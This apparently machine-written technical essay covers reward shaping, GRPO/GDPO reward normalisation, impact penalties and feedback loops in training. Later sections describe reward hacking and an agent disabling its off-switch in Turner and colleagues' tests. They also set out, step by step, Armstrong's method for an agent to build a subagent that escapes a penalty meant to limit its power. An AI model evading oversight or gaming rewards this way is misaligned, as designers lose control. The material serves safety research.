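The part in square brackets cancels as before. From the remaining term, the agent receives a reward of (1 − γ) times the score of the state it ends the step in. It receives this at every step, even when it stays put. At a score of 1 and γ = 0.9, the reward is 0.1 per step.

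The plain change gives no reward to an agent that stays put, but an agent that has climbed keeps more of its reward the longer it delays dropping back. For example, an agent that climbs from 0 to 1 receives 1 immediately and loses 1 when it drops back to 0. If it drops ten steps later, discounting reduces that loss to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the agent keeps 0.65. A reward of 0.1 on each of those ten steps would have the same discounted total.

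A variety bonus based on the plain change in topics from one visit to the next still rewards variety, but at only (1 − γ) of its nominal weight, which is a tenth at γ = 0.9 and a hundredth at γ = 0.99. It is the same as the bonus that compares each feed with its 30-visit average, except that the average covers a single visit. Drive-reduction rewards, which reward an agent for bringing a quantity such as its energy closer to a target, often have the same form.

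Omitting the discount correction is common. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, notes that these functions don't enforce the correction and so aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, describes its progress rewards as potential-based shaping, but its formula rewards the change in potential without the discount factor. In a discounted return, this leaves a small reward at each step for staying in a high-potential state. Rewarding the state itself would be worse. A robot that earned reward at every step for having the new bulb in its socket would do best to finish that part and then wait until time ran out. Under the benchmark's formula, progress on the ladder can earn at most 5 over an episode, however long the episode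 lasts.

When γ is 1, there is nothing to leave out, and the plain change is the correct form. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, prove that differences of this kind are also the only progress rewards that pay nothing for going round in circles. Let progress be a number from 0 to 1, and let F(p, q) be the payment for moving from progress p to progress q. They call F loop-neutral if its payments add up to zero around every closed loop, and show that this holds exactly when

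F(p, q) = h(q) − h(p)

for some function h. One direction is the cancellation above. For the other, define h(x) as F(0, x), the payment for going from 0 to x. The loop from 0 to x and back must pay zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to p to q and back to 0 must also pay zero, so h(p) + F(p, q) − h(q) = 0, which rearranges to the formula.

A loop-neutral term can still affect the agent's total reward. It adds h(final progress) − h(initial progress), so an agent that finishes further along earns more. Chen, Qin and colleagues use this term to reward completed subgoals in an agent that answers questions by inspecting a series of images.

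A cumulative reward gives the agent its current level of progress at every step, whereas a reward based on the plain change gives only the progress made on that step. Take a task with five equal subgoals, the last of which is giving the answer, and a budget of ten steps. Under the cumulative reward, an agent that completes four subgoals on the first step and then never answers receives 0.8 ten times, for a total of 8. An agent that progresses steadily and answers on the last step receives 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5. The cumulative reward is therefore higher for the agent that never answers, while the plain change gives that agent a total of 0.8 and the agent that answers a total of 1.

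### Constant rewards

In a task that never ends, a constant reward per step doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. With γ = 0.9, for example, a penalty of 1 per step lowers every return by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A constant step penalty can change which policy is best if the agent controls when the episode ends. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a goal worth 10 is twelve steps away, and a pit that ends the episode is one step away. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns 10 − 12 = −2 and jumping into the pit returns −1, so the best policy is to jump. If there were no penalty, the goal would return 10 and the pit 0, so the best policy would be to walk to the goal.

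The designer presumably wanted the agent to hurry, and a smaller step cost would have done that safely. The goal takes eleven more steps than the pit, so it remains the better choice as long as each step costs less than 10/11, or about 0.91. At a cost of 0.5, the goal nets 4 and the pit −0.5. The calculation is quick, but the designer has to think of the pit as an option first.

A positive constant has the opposite effect. If each step earned 1, the walk to the goal would earn 22, but an agent that wandered until a 100-step time limit would earn 100. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes. Giving a bonus only once, at a milestone, stops it from accumulating but can still change which route the agent prefers.

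It isn't always obvious how an episode can end. If users can delete the video app, adding 1 to the reward for every visit gives the agent a bonus for keeping them, even though it looks like a change of units, because only visits that take place earn the extra 1.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* how to make a constant inert in a task that ends. They add a constant c to the score of every state except the final ones, which lowers the shaping reward by c(1 − γ) on each ordinary step and by c on the last. A penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.9 corresponds to c = 10, so it becomes inert if the penalty on the last step is 10 instead of 1. In effect, the last penalty includes the penalties for all the steps the agent will never take. Few designers would want this, since it removes the agent's reason to hurry, but it shows that the reason came from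 avoiding those later penalties.

### An inert term can still change what the agent learns

All of this concerns which policies are best. It doesn't settle which policy the agent will find, or how it will behave while looking.

One reason is that shaping changes the learner's starting point. Many algorithms keep Q-values, running estimates of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with each Q-value raised by the state's potential. The potential works as a first guess at how good each state is. A good guess speeds up learning, but a bad one can slow it without limit by steering the agent away from the useful parts of the environment, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from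 LLM Feedback* (2026). Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that even adding the same constant to every score affects learning, although it doesn't change the ordering of policies.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects in 160 training runs. Their agent sees only nearby squares and has to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. They trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that updates the policy directly, and set γ to 0.99. Two of their shaping terms had the correct form and differed only in whether the score used the straight-line distance to the goal or the length of the shortest walkable path.

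On the lava map with a seven-by-seven view, the agent's success rate averaged over training was 56% without shaping, 84% with the walkable path and 45% with the straight line. With ten runs of each, the gap between 45% and 56% could easily be chance. The agent also died more often with shaping. During the first 500,000 steps, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping and 53.3% with the straight line. Scores on the map are negative distances, while the score at the end of an episode is 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore gives an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping rewards cancel over an episode, so dying is never the best policy, but the agent has to learn this from episodes in which it dies.

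The opposite mistake was much worse. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewards moving closer to the goal but doesn't penalize moving away, as Randløv and Alstrøm had done. An agent that steps back and forth between two squares forever earns about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results is still unexplained. When a wall replaced the lava and the agent had a smaller view, three of the ten runs with the walkable-path score never learned, while all ten runs without shaping succeeded in learning. One plausible cause was that the correct formula, combined with negative scores, gives the agent a small reward for standing still, which grows with distance from the goal. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time did collect more undiscounted reward than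 episodes that reached the goal. But when they raised all the scores by 1, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty, two runs in ten still failed.

### Terms that drop out of the update

Language-model training adds a way for terms to vanish that doesn't depend on the return at all. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, applies group normalisation to the sum of each response's reward terms:

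advantage = (response's total − group mean) / group spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the totals. Responses with positive advantages become more likely, and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0 for correctness, and all four also earn 1 for using the right format. The totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The format term raises every total and the mean by 1 and doesn't change the spread, so the advantages are the same as they would be without it. The term also has no effect on the advantages if no response uses the right format. A chart of average reward would show the format term at its maximum in the first case and at zero in the second, but the term doesn't affect the update in either case.

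A term can cancel out in most groups when a behaviour is very rare or very common. If the model uses the right format 1% of the time, the chance that none of 16 responses uses it is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. The chance that all 16 use it is the same if the model gets the format right 99% of the time. The second case is less worrying, because any response with the wrong format will differ from the rest, and the term will affect training again. In the first case, the term can't reinforce the right format until a response happens to use it. A term that depends only on the prompt always cancels out, because it never varies within a group.

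Terms can also lose information even when they vary, as in the earlier example from *GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from NVIDIA, with two yes-or-no rewards and two responses. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. This is inevitable with only two responses, because dividing by the spread leaves only which one did better.

The obvious repair, to stop dividing by the spread, failed for one of the reward terms in *GDPO*'s tool-calling experiment. The experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B, to call software tools correctly and to lay out its output in a required format. The model got the format right 5% of the time before training, 76% after ordinary GRPO training, and 0% after training without the division. *GDPO* attributes the failure to instability but doesn't establish the cause.

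### Normalising each term separately

The paper's remedy, also called GDPO, normalises each reward term within the group before adding the terms. It then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of terms. Before this rescaling, a response that wins on one term gets 0.71 and one that wins on both gets 1.41.

A selection of results, each from training the same model with both methods, gives an idea of the gains:

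| Task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling (1.5B model) | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME competition mathematics (7B model) | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests programming, two reward terms (7B model) | Tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Over the length limit | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| CodeContests programming, three reward terms (7B model) | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
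| | Over the length limit | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| | Code with bugs | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The gains are modest, and a few of the mathematics comparisons slightly favor the other method. The 7B model scored 55.4% on AIME before this training, which rewarded both correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Both methods made the model's responses much shorter and somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell less with GDPO.

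Other groups report similar benefits. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with GDPO answered questions about images about 2% more accurately on average than models trained with GRPO. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple on image captions, found that GDPO also helped with rewards that take any value from 0 to 1. It also proves that GRPO's advantage depends on a response's rewards only through their sum. A caption that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for fluency therefore gets the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since a designer who adds two terms with equal weights has declared those captions equally good.

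Normalising each reward separately doesn't prevent every cancellation. Suppose that, of three responses, two satisfy only the first reward and one satisfies only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. With equal weights, separate normalisation does the same, because each response satisfies one reward exactly when it fails the other, so the two normalised terms cancel. *GDPO* nevertheless offers this as a case where its method does better. With three rewards, the method can separate responses whose totals are equal. If two of four responses satisfy only A, one only B and one only C, the first two get advantages of −0.13 and the others 0.13. This favours the rarer behaviours, although the designer weighted all three equally.

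This is a general side effect. When a share p of the responses satisfies a yes-or-no term, each of them gets an advantage from that term of

√((1 − p)/p)

If 1 response in 16 satisfies the term, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. (It is 3.75 under the formula for the standard deviation that gives 0.71 above.) If 8 in 16 satisfy it, each gets an advantage of 1. If 15 in 16 do, each gets about 0.26, and the one that fails gets −3.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, so variation in other terms reduces how much a rare term adds to the advantage. If half of the 16 responses are also correct, and correctness has the same weight, the rare term adds only between 1.5 and 1.9 to its one response.

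Hard tasks may require a strong push for rare successes, but that push may also magnify a fluke, such as a single response that a faulty checker accepted. As the behaviour spreads, the push on each response weakens but more responses receive it, so the total over the group rises from 3.9 with one success to 8 with eight.

Dividing by the spread removes the scale of the reward, so a term that varies between 0 and 0.01 gets the same normalised advantages as one that varies between 0 and 100. Implementations usually add a small constant to the spread before dividing, but this protects against terms that barely vary only when their spread is about as small as the constant.

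### Checking a term in practice

The designer first tries to write the term as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ depends only on the state and is zero wherever an episode ends. This algebraic test comes first because it needs no training. If the algebra is difficult, the designer can instead run several paths from the same start to the end of the episode and compare the term's discounted sums. The term cancels if the sums are equal on every path; otherwise, the differences show which behaviour it favours.

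Small details of the code can stop a term from cancelling. Clipping a safe term's value at zero turns it into the term that made all 20 grid runs fail. If the scores change during training, Bahrpeyma explains, the term still cancels as long as each step uses the old state's score from when the agent left it and the new state's score from when the agent arrived. It stops cancelling if the program stores old steps and later updates only one of the two scores. Algebra also misses terms that nearly cancel, unless the designer calculates the remainder, and it can't predict how a term will affect learning.

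Removing the term and retraining shows what it does in practice. Chen, Qin and colleagues did this with their image-inspecting agent, using a 3B model and 500 test episodes. The agent fully completed 25.8% of the episodes with the progress term and 23.8% without it. With the cumulative version of the term, it completed 22.6%, no better than with no progress term. But the agent completed a larger share of subgoals without the term (54.1%) than with it (51.8%), so whether a term appears to help can depend on what the designer measures.

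Noise can also hide an effect or look like one. With 500 test episodes, a two-point gap is a difference of ten episodes. Chen, Qin and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling the test episodes, which doesn't account for differences between training runs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar repeated their training ten times per condition, but could still only place the straight-line score's effect on average success on the lava map between −39 and +16 percentage points. A null result that imprecise is weak evidence that a term has no effect. Even if removing a term truly makes no difference, the term may still be useful, because another term may reward the same behaviour and compensate for its removal. Removing both would reveal this.

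Logging takes much less compute. For each term, the training program records how much the reward varies within each group and the share of groups in which it varies. *Fiatlux* already logs every reward term separately, but only as totals per episode, so a term that every response satisfies can look the same as one that affects the update. The variance needs to be plotted over time because a term may vary for the first hundred steps and then stop. This check misses terms that vary but offset one another, like the mirror-image pair above, so the program should also log the correlation between terms.

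The last check is to vary the weight. A term that is exactly inert stays inert at any weight, even a negative one, so if a large change of weight alters the best policy in a small test environment, the term is not inert. The results are harder to interpret in full-scale training. *GDPO* describes a sweep on the 7B mathematics model that kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on brevity from 1. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25, so a designer who had stopped at 0.5 might have concluded that the term did nothing.

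According to the paper, brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, so the model learns it first whatever the weight. Lack of variance probably also contributes, because once nearly every response is short enough, the weight multiplies a term that is zero in most groups. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was also correct made the weight's effect more predictable. It also raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though 12.3% of responses now exceeded the length limit.

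A weight test can also fail because the weight is applied in the wrong place. When each reward term is normalised separately, multiplying a raw reward by 10 also multiplies its spread by 10, so dividing by the spread cancels the weight. The weight has to multiply the normalised advantage instead, or every term will appear to have no effect.

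## Penalties the agent can neutralise by its own later actions

A reward term that doesn't cancel in the algebra can still stop doing its job because of what the agent does later. Impact penalties, which charge the agent for changing the world, are a clear example. They save the designer from having to list everything the agent shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

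reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world with which the designer compares the present state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β is a weight. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room walks round a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps. An agent asked for an omelette still breaks the eggs, because otherwise it gets no task reward.

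### Measuring the change

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after the agent breaks one vase, breaking a hundred more adds no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, a penalty equal to the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. In a world without chance events, the reachability of a state is γ to the power of the number of steps the agent takes to get there, or 0 if it can't get there. Suppose γ is 1 and the world contains only two vases, so it has four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75.

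Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this to attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent isn't pursuing, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent would get under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then pursued only that reward. Turner and colleagues also divide the sum by a scale factor. The idea is that an action that greatly affects the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also affects its ability to pursue the goal the designer should have written down. In their small grid worlds, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

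The absolute value penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. In Turner and colleagues' test, the agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but it penalises the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty, even though its task has nothing to do with sushi.

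The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting.

In another of their grids, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalised at every step while the vase is safe. If the penalty is 1 per step and 19 steps remain, an agent that rescues the vase and keeps it off the belt gets 50 − 19 = 31. An agent that puts the vase back after two steps gets 50 − 2 = 48, and the vase breaks. Undoing the rescue prevents further penalties but, unlike with a difference of scores, doesn't cancel the earlier ones.

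Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on this grid with eight penalties that used the inaction baseline. Five produced offsetting, and a sixth sometimes did. With no penalty, the agents scored 0.98 out of 1, so the penalty caused the damage. The two penalties that worked applied only to losses and didn't discount reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so these penalties didn't apply to it and the agent had nothing to offset.

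The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised for the rescue once, when it collects the reward. From then on the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so leaving it alone adds no penalty. With this baseline, the agent did not offset under any of the eight penalties. Turner and colleagues found the same in their own version of the grid, where attainable utility preservation passed with the stepwise baseline and failed with the inaction baseline.

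### What the stepwise baseline lets through

A baseline that goes back only one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact on the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Turner and colleagues found a similar problem with the off-switch. Their agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and one auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step the agent stays on. At their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 250 if the formula compared it with being shut down. But the formula compares it with doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary reward. The agent can still disable the switch on that next step, so the penalty is at most 1.

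The usual remedy is a rollout, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing for some time after the action. The penalty compares this future with one in which the agent also skipped the action. This accounts for delayed damage, but it can also remove the agent's reason to prevent that damage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door.

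Closing the door is also offsetting, but the designer wants the agent to do it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between undoing a means to the task, such as the open door, and undoing the task's intended result, such as the safe vase. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

Both baselines also rely on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Rollouts can also make the penalty too large, because each turn of the wheel that prevents a crash counts as a large change.

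*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a reward for keeping future tasks achievable. To stop harmful offsetting, the designer also rewards every state in which the current task is complete. In the example with a penalty of 1 per step, earning 3 for each step the vase is off the belt would give the agent a reason to leave it off. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward this large may also lead the agent to ignore side effects of the finished task, and that it gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to find the consequences of the goal and protecting only those from offsetting, but they don't know how to extend this to tasks without a goal state, and they conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

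### A second agent that the penalty doesn't cover

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, whatever its earlier actions have set in motion. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how an agent could exploit this. A subagent here is a second agent that the first one builds.

In Armstrong's grid world, a robot called A earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty is based on how well A could do if it dropped its task and went straight to a red button, which it has no need to press. This value is γ^d, where d is A's distance from the red button. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.59 at five steps and 0.73 at three, so A incurs a penalty for moving closer.

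The red button represents a kind of power the designer doesn't want A to have. In an earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot can reach the button only by teleporting, so the penalty discourages A from approaching the squares that would let it teleport.

With the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, A can escape the penalty in four moves:

1. A assembles a subagent from parts lying beside it. A could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so the figure doesn't change and A pays nothing.
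2. A programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to pursue the blue button however it likes.
3. A switches it on. If A headed for the red button now, the idle subagent would neither help nor get in the way, so the figure is still the same.
4. A does nothing from then on. Its actual behaviour now matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

Inaction rollouts, in which A does nothing, close part of this gap because they compare a future that contains the subagent with one that doesn't. In effect, they turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when A builds the subagent. The subagent then has to keep A's figure close to what it would have been otherwise, but it still has a lot of freedom because the figure refers only to A.

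Suppose the designer uses the inaction baseline and penalises only gains in ability. A starts eight steps from the red button, where its ability to press the button is 0.43. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so if the penalty is heavy, A takes a winding corridor instead. This takes 28 turns, which reduces a reward of 1 to 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. A subagent can take the direct route in nine turns. When it is one step from the red button, its ability to press the button is 0.9, but the penalty still uses A's ability, which remains 0.43 because A hasn't moved. If building the subagent takes five turns, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth 0.23.

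For this to work, A has to give up some control. If the subagent would obey an order to press the red button, A could get the button pressed in one turn, and its figure would rise to 0.9. The subagent also can't press the button on its own initiative, because A's figure would rise as the subagent approached the button, since A could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting. So the penalty still stops the subagent from pressing the button, but not from becoming able to press it.

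A may not even need a subagent. Armstrong points out that if A could stop itself from turning while it walks, it could take the direct route without raising its figure, because it could no longer turn towards the red button. The penalty depends on what A could do later, so A can lower it by restricting its later actions.

Armstrong summarises which penalties a subagent can undermine:

| What the penalty charges for | Undermined with the stepwise baseline? | Undermined with the inaction baseline? |
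|---|---|---|
| Changes in a list of facts about the world | Yes | No |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

With rollouts in which A does nothing, the inaction column applies to both baselines. Relative reachability, in the second row, still works because A is penalised for weakening itself. If A is 15 steps from the red button and gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent, its reachability value for the button falls from 0.21 to 0, and it is penalised for the loss. Attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses. Armstrong thinks that an agent could probably build a subagent that satisfies both restrictions, and that this would mostly undermine the penalty.

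In the table, the inaction baseline is more robust to subagents, but it is also the one that leads the agent to put the vase back on the belt.

### Replies to the subagent argument

One reply is that building the subagent would itself trigger the penalty. In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another post in Armstrong's series, a commenter suggests choosing auxiliary rewards that any subagent would affect. For example, one auxiliary reward could be given for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. If A does nothing after building the subagent, the subagent's movements will earn this reward, so the rollout will show a difference and A will be penalised.

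In a comment on the same post, Armstrong doubts that a designer could do this without a general way of recognising subagents, though the commenter thinks it is enough to recognise the starting state. Armstrong's stronger objection is that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for other useful actions, some of which must still be worth taking if the agent is to do anything. In the example above, the subagent raises A's discounted reward from 0.05 to 0.23, so a one-off penalty worth less than about 0.18 wouldn't deter A. The reply shows that building a subagent can carry a penalty, but not that the penalty would be large enough to prevent it.

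Another reply is that the subagent's commitments limit what it can do. It has to keep A's figure steady for every auxiliary reward, and if it were going to weaken A, A would incur a penalty for that when building it. Armstrong answers that the subagent needs no special commitments. It can have the same goal as A, to maximise the task reward minus the penalty on A, and it can adjust A's abilities to keep that penalty low.

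This reply is stronger when the penalty uses many auxiliary rewards, because one subagent has to keep many figures steady at once. Armstrong admits that this imposes a lot of constraints, but expects a capable agent to find a way, especially since the penalty only has to be lower than it is for the alternatives. The original grid experiments can't settle this, because Turner and colleagues' agents could only move or stay put and had no way to build anything.

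The penalty could also add up what A and the subagent could each do. This would work in the grid world if the designer knew which objects to include. But A could replace the subagent with a boulder and roll it onto the blue button. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could do if it decided to go to the red button, and Armstrong sees no clear line between a boulder kept on course by physics and a robot kept on course by its program. Including every capable agent would mean including people, which might give the agent a reason to stop them from getting better at whatever the penalty measures.

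Turner, responding to the teleportation example, called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. Later work has made some progress by changing the assumptions. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five objectives in order of priority, the fourth of which is a version of attainable utility preservation. Any agent it creates inherits all five by definition, so a subagent would also be penalised for its own impact. This blocks Armstrong's construction as long as the agent can create others only through the approved command, but it doesn't cover a robot that A builds from loose parts. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the safety rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

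In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a similar penalty to language-model agents. But they compare outside overseers' scores for each action with their scores for a cautious default, so the penalty needn't depend on what the agent could do later.

### Checking for a stand-in the agent can hold still

The designer should check whether the agent can hold the measured quantity constant while changing what it stands for. In Armstrong's grid world, the quantity is A's distance from a button, and it stands for the power that A has brought into the world. For each term, the designer should write down the quantity and what it stands for, then look for actions that affect one but not the other. Good candidates are undoing the work after collecting the reward, starting a process and then doing nothing, passing the work to something the term doesn't cover,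 and giving up an option that the term counts.

The video app can neutralise a penalty in the same way. Suppose its designer wants to leave users' tastes alone, and penalises any change in how a user's clicks divide between cookery and travel. At first the user clicks on half the videos of each kind, and the app shows two of each, so each topic gets one click per visit on average. Some months later, the user clicks on 80% of cookery videos and 40% of travel videos. If the app now shows one cookery video and two travel videos, each topic gets 0.8 clicks per visit on average. The split is still even, so the penalty is zero, although the user is now twice as likely to click on a cookery video as on a travel video. Measuring clicks per video shown would reveal the change, and the app couldn't hide it just by showing fewer cookery videos.

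## Testing whether a term reinforces itself

A reward term that doesn't cancel out affects what the agent does, and the agent's behaviour may then increase the reward the term gives for more of that behaviour. The loop gain, g, measures the strength of this feedback. It is the amount of extra behaviour that one extra unit of behaviour produces on the next pass round the loop.

Suppose the designer of the video app makes a lasting change that, on its own, would add one cookery video to every hundred slots. Users click on some of these videos, and the next round of training responds by adding g more. The round after that adds another g², so the total is

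1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. At a gain of 0.5 the change ends up twice as large as the designer intended, and at 0.9 ten times as large. At a gain of 1 every round adds as much as the last, and above 1 every round adds more. The sum then has no limit, and growth stops only when something runs out, such as the slots in the feed.

The gain of a loop is the product of the strengths of its arrows. If an extra cookery video brings 0.2 extra clicks, and each extra click leads retraining to add 2.5 cookery videos, the gain is 0.5. Cutting any arrow reduces the gain to zero. When two loops run through the same behaviour, their gains add. A loop through users' tastes with a gain of 0.5 doubles a change, and a loop through retraining with a gain of 0.4 multiplies it by about 1.7. Together they have a gain of 0.9 and multiply the change by ten. A designer who checked each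 loop separately could therefore wrongly pass both.

### Estimating the gain

The designer can estimate the gain by nudging the behaviour and measuring how much of the nudge comes back:

1. Make two copies of the current policy. Raise the behaviour slightly in one of them, for instance by training it briefly on examples of that behaviour.
2. Remove whatever caused the rise, and measure the behaviour in both copies.
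3. Run each copy through one full round of acting, collecting rewards and updating.
4. Measure again. The gain is the new difference divided by the old one.

If cookery fills 24% of the slots in one copy and 20% in the other, and a round later it fills 24.4% and 22%, the gain is 2.4/4 = 0.6. A lasting change would end up 2.5 times its original size. Small errors in the measured difference can change this multiplier a lot. If the new difference could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 points, the gain is between 0.35 and 0.85, and the multiplier is between 1.5 and 6.7.

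A policy's parameters carry over from one round to the next, so some of the difference would persist without the term. Repeating the test with the term's weight set to zero shows how much of the difference the term causes. Each round also has to cover the whole loop. If the app retrains monthly, a round takes a month, and a test that stops after one day of visits will miss the feedback.

### A majority vote on one prompt

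The majority-vote reward is simple enough to calculate the gain exactly. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a problem and gives the wrong one with probability p = 0.60. Nobody supplies the right answer. Instead, the training program draws three samples and gives a reward of 1 to whichever answer most of them contain. The wrong answer wins if at least two of the three samples contain it, which has probability

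m = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

or 0.648. The wrong answer therefore earns 0.648 on average and the right one 0.352, a difference of 2m − 1 = 0.296. The average reward over both answers is closer to that of the more common one, so the wrong answer's advantage is (1 − p)(2m − 1). If the update changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the new probability of the wrong answer is

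p + p(1 − p)(2m − 1)

Starting from 0.60, this gives 0.67, then 0.78, then 0.91. With the true answer as the target, the same rule would give 0.36, 0.13 and 0.02. The vote also helps whenever the model is usually right. If the wrong answer starts at 0.40, its probability falls to 0.33, 0.22 and 0.09. (Real updates are much smaller, so the same drift takes many more steps.)

If the wrong answer's probability started at 0.61 instead of 0.60, it would reach about 0.687 after one update instead of 0.671. The gain is therefore about 1.6, of which 1 comes from the probability carrying over and the rest from the vote. By the time the probability reaches 0.91, the gain is only 0.3, because the probability can't rise much further. A designer who first measured the gain then would get a low figure even though the loop had already reinforced the wrong answer. The test is therefore best run at the start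 of training and repeated as training continues.

Taking more votes doesn't help with this problem. With a very large sample, the answer that the model gives 60% of the time wins almost every vote, and the first update raises its share to 84%.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version. If the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, that probability converges to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

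### Collapse over a full training run

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 responses to each. At first the model improved on competition problems outside the training data about as fast as it did when trained on true answers. On DAPO, a difficult collection of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model.

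As accuracy fell, the reward from the model's own votes suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with some incoherent text and the number 1. This policy earns the maximum reward because every vote is unanimous.

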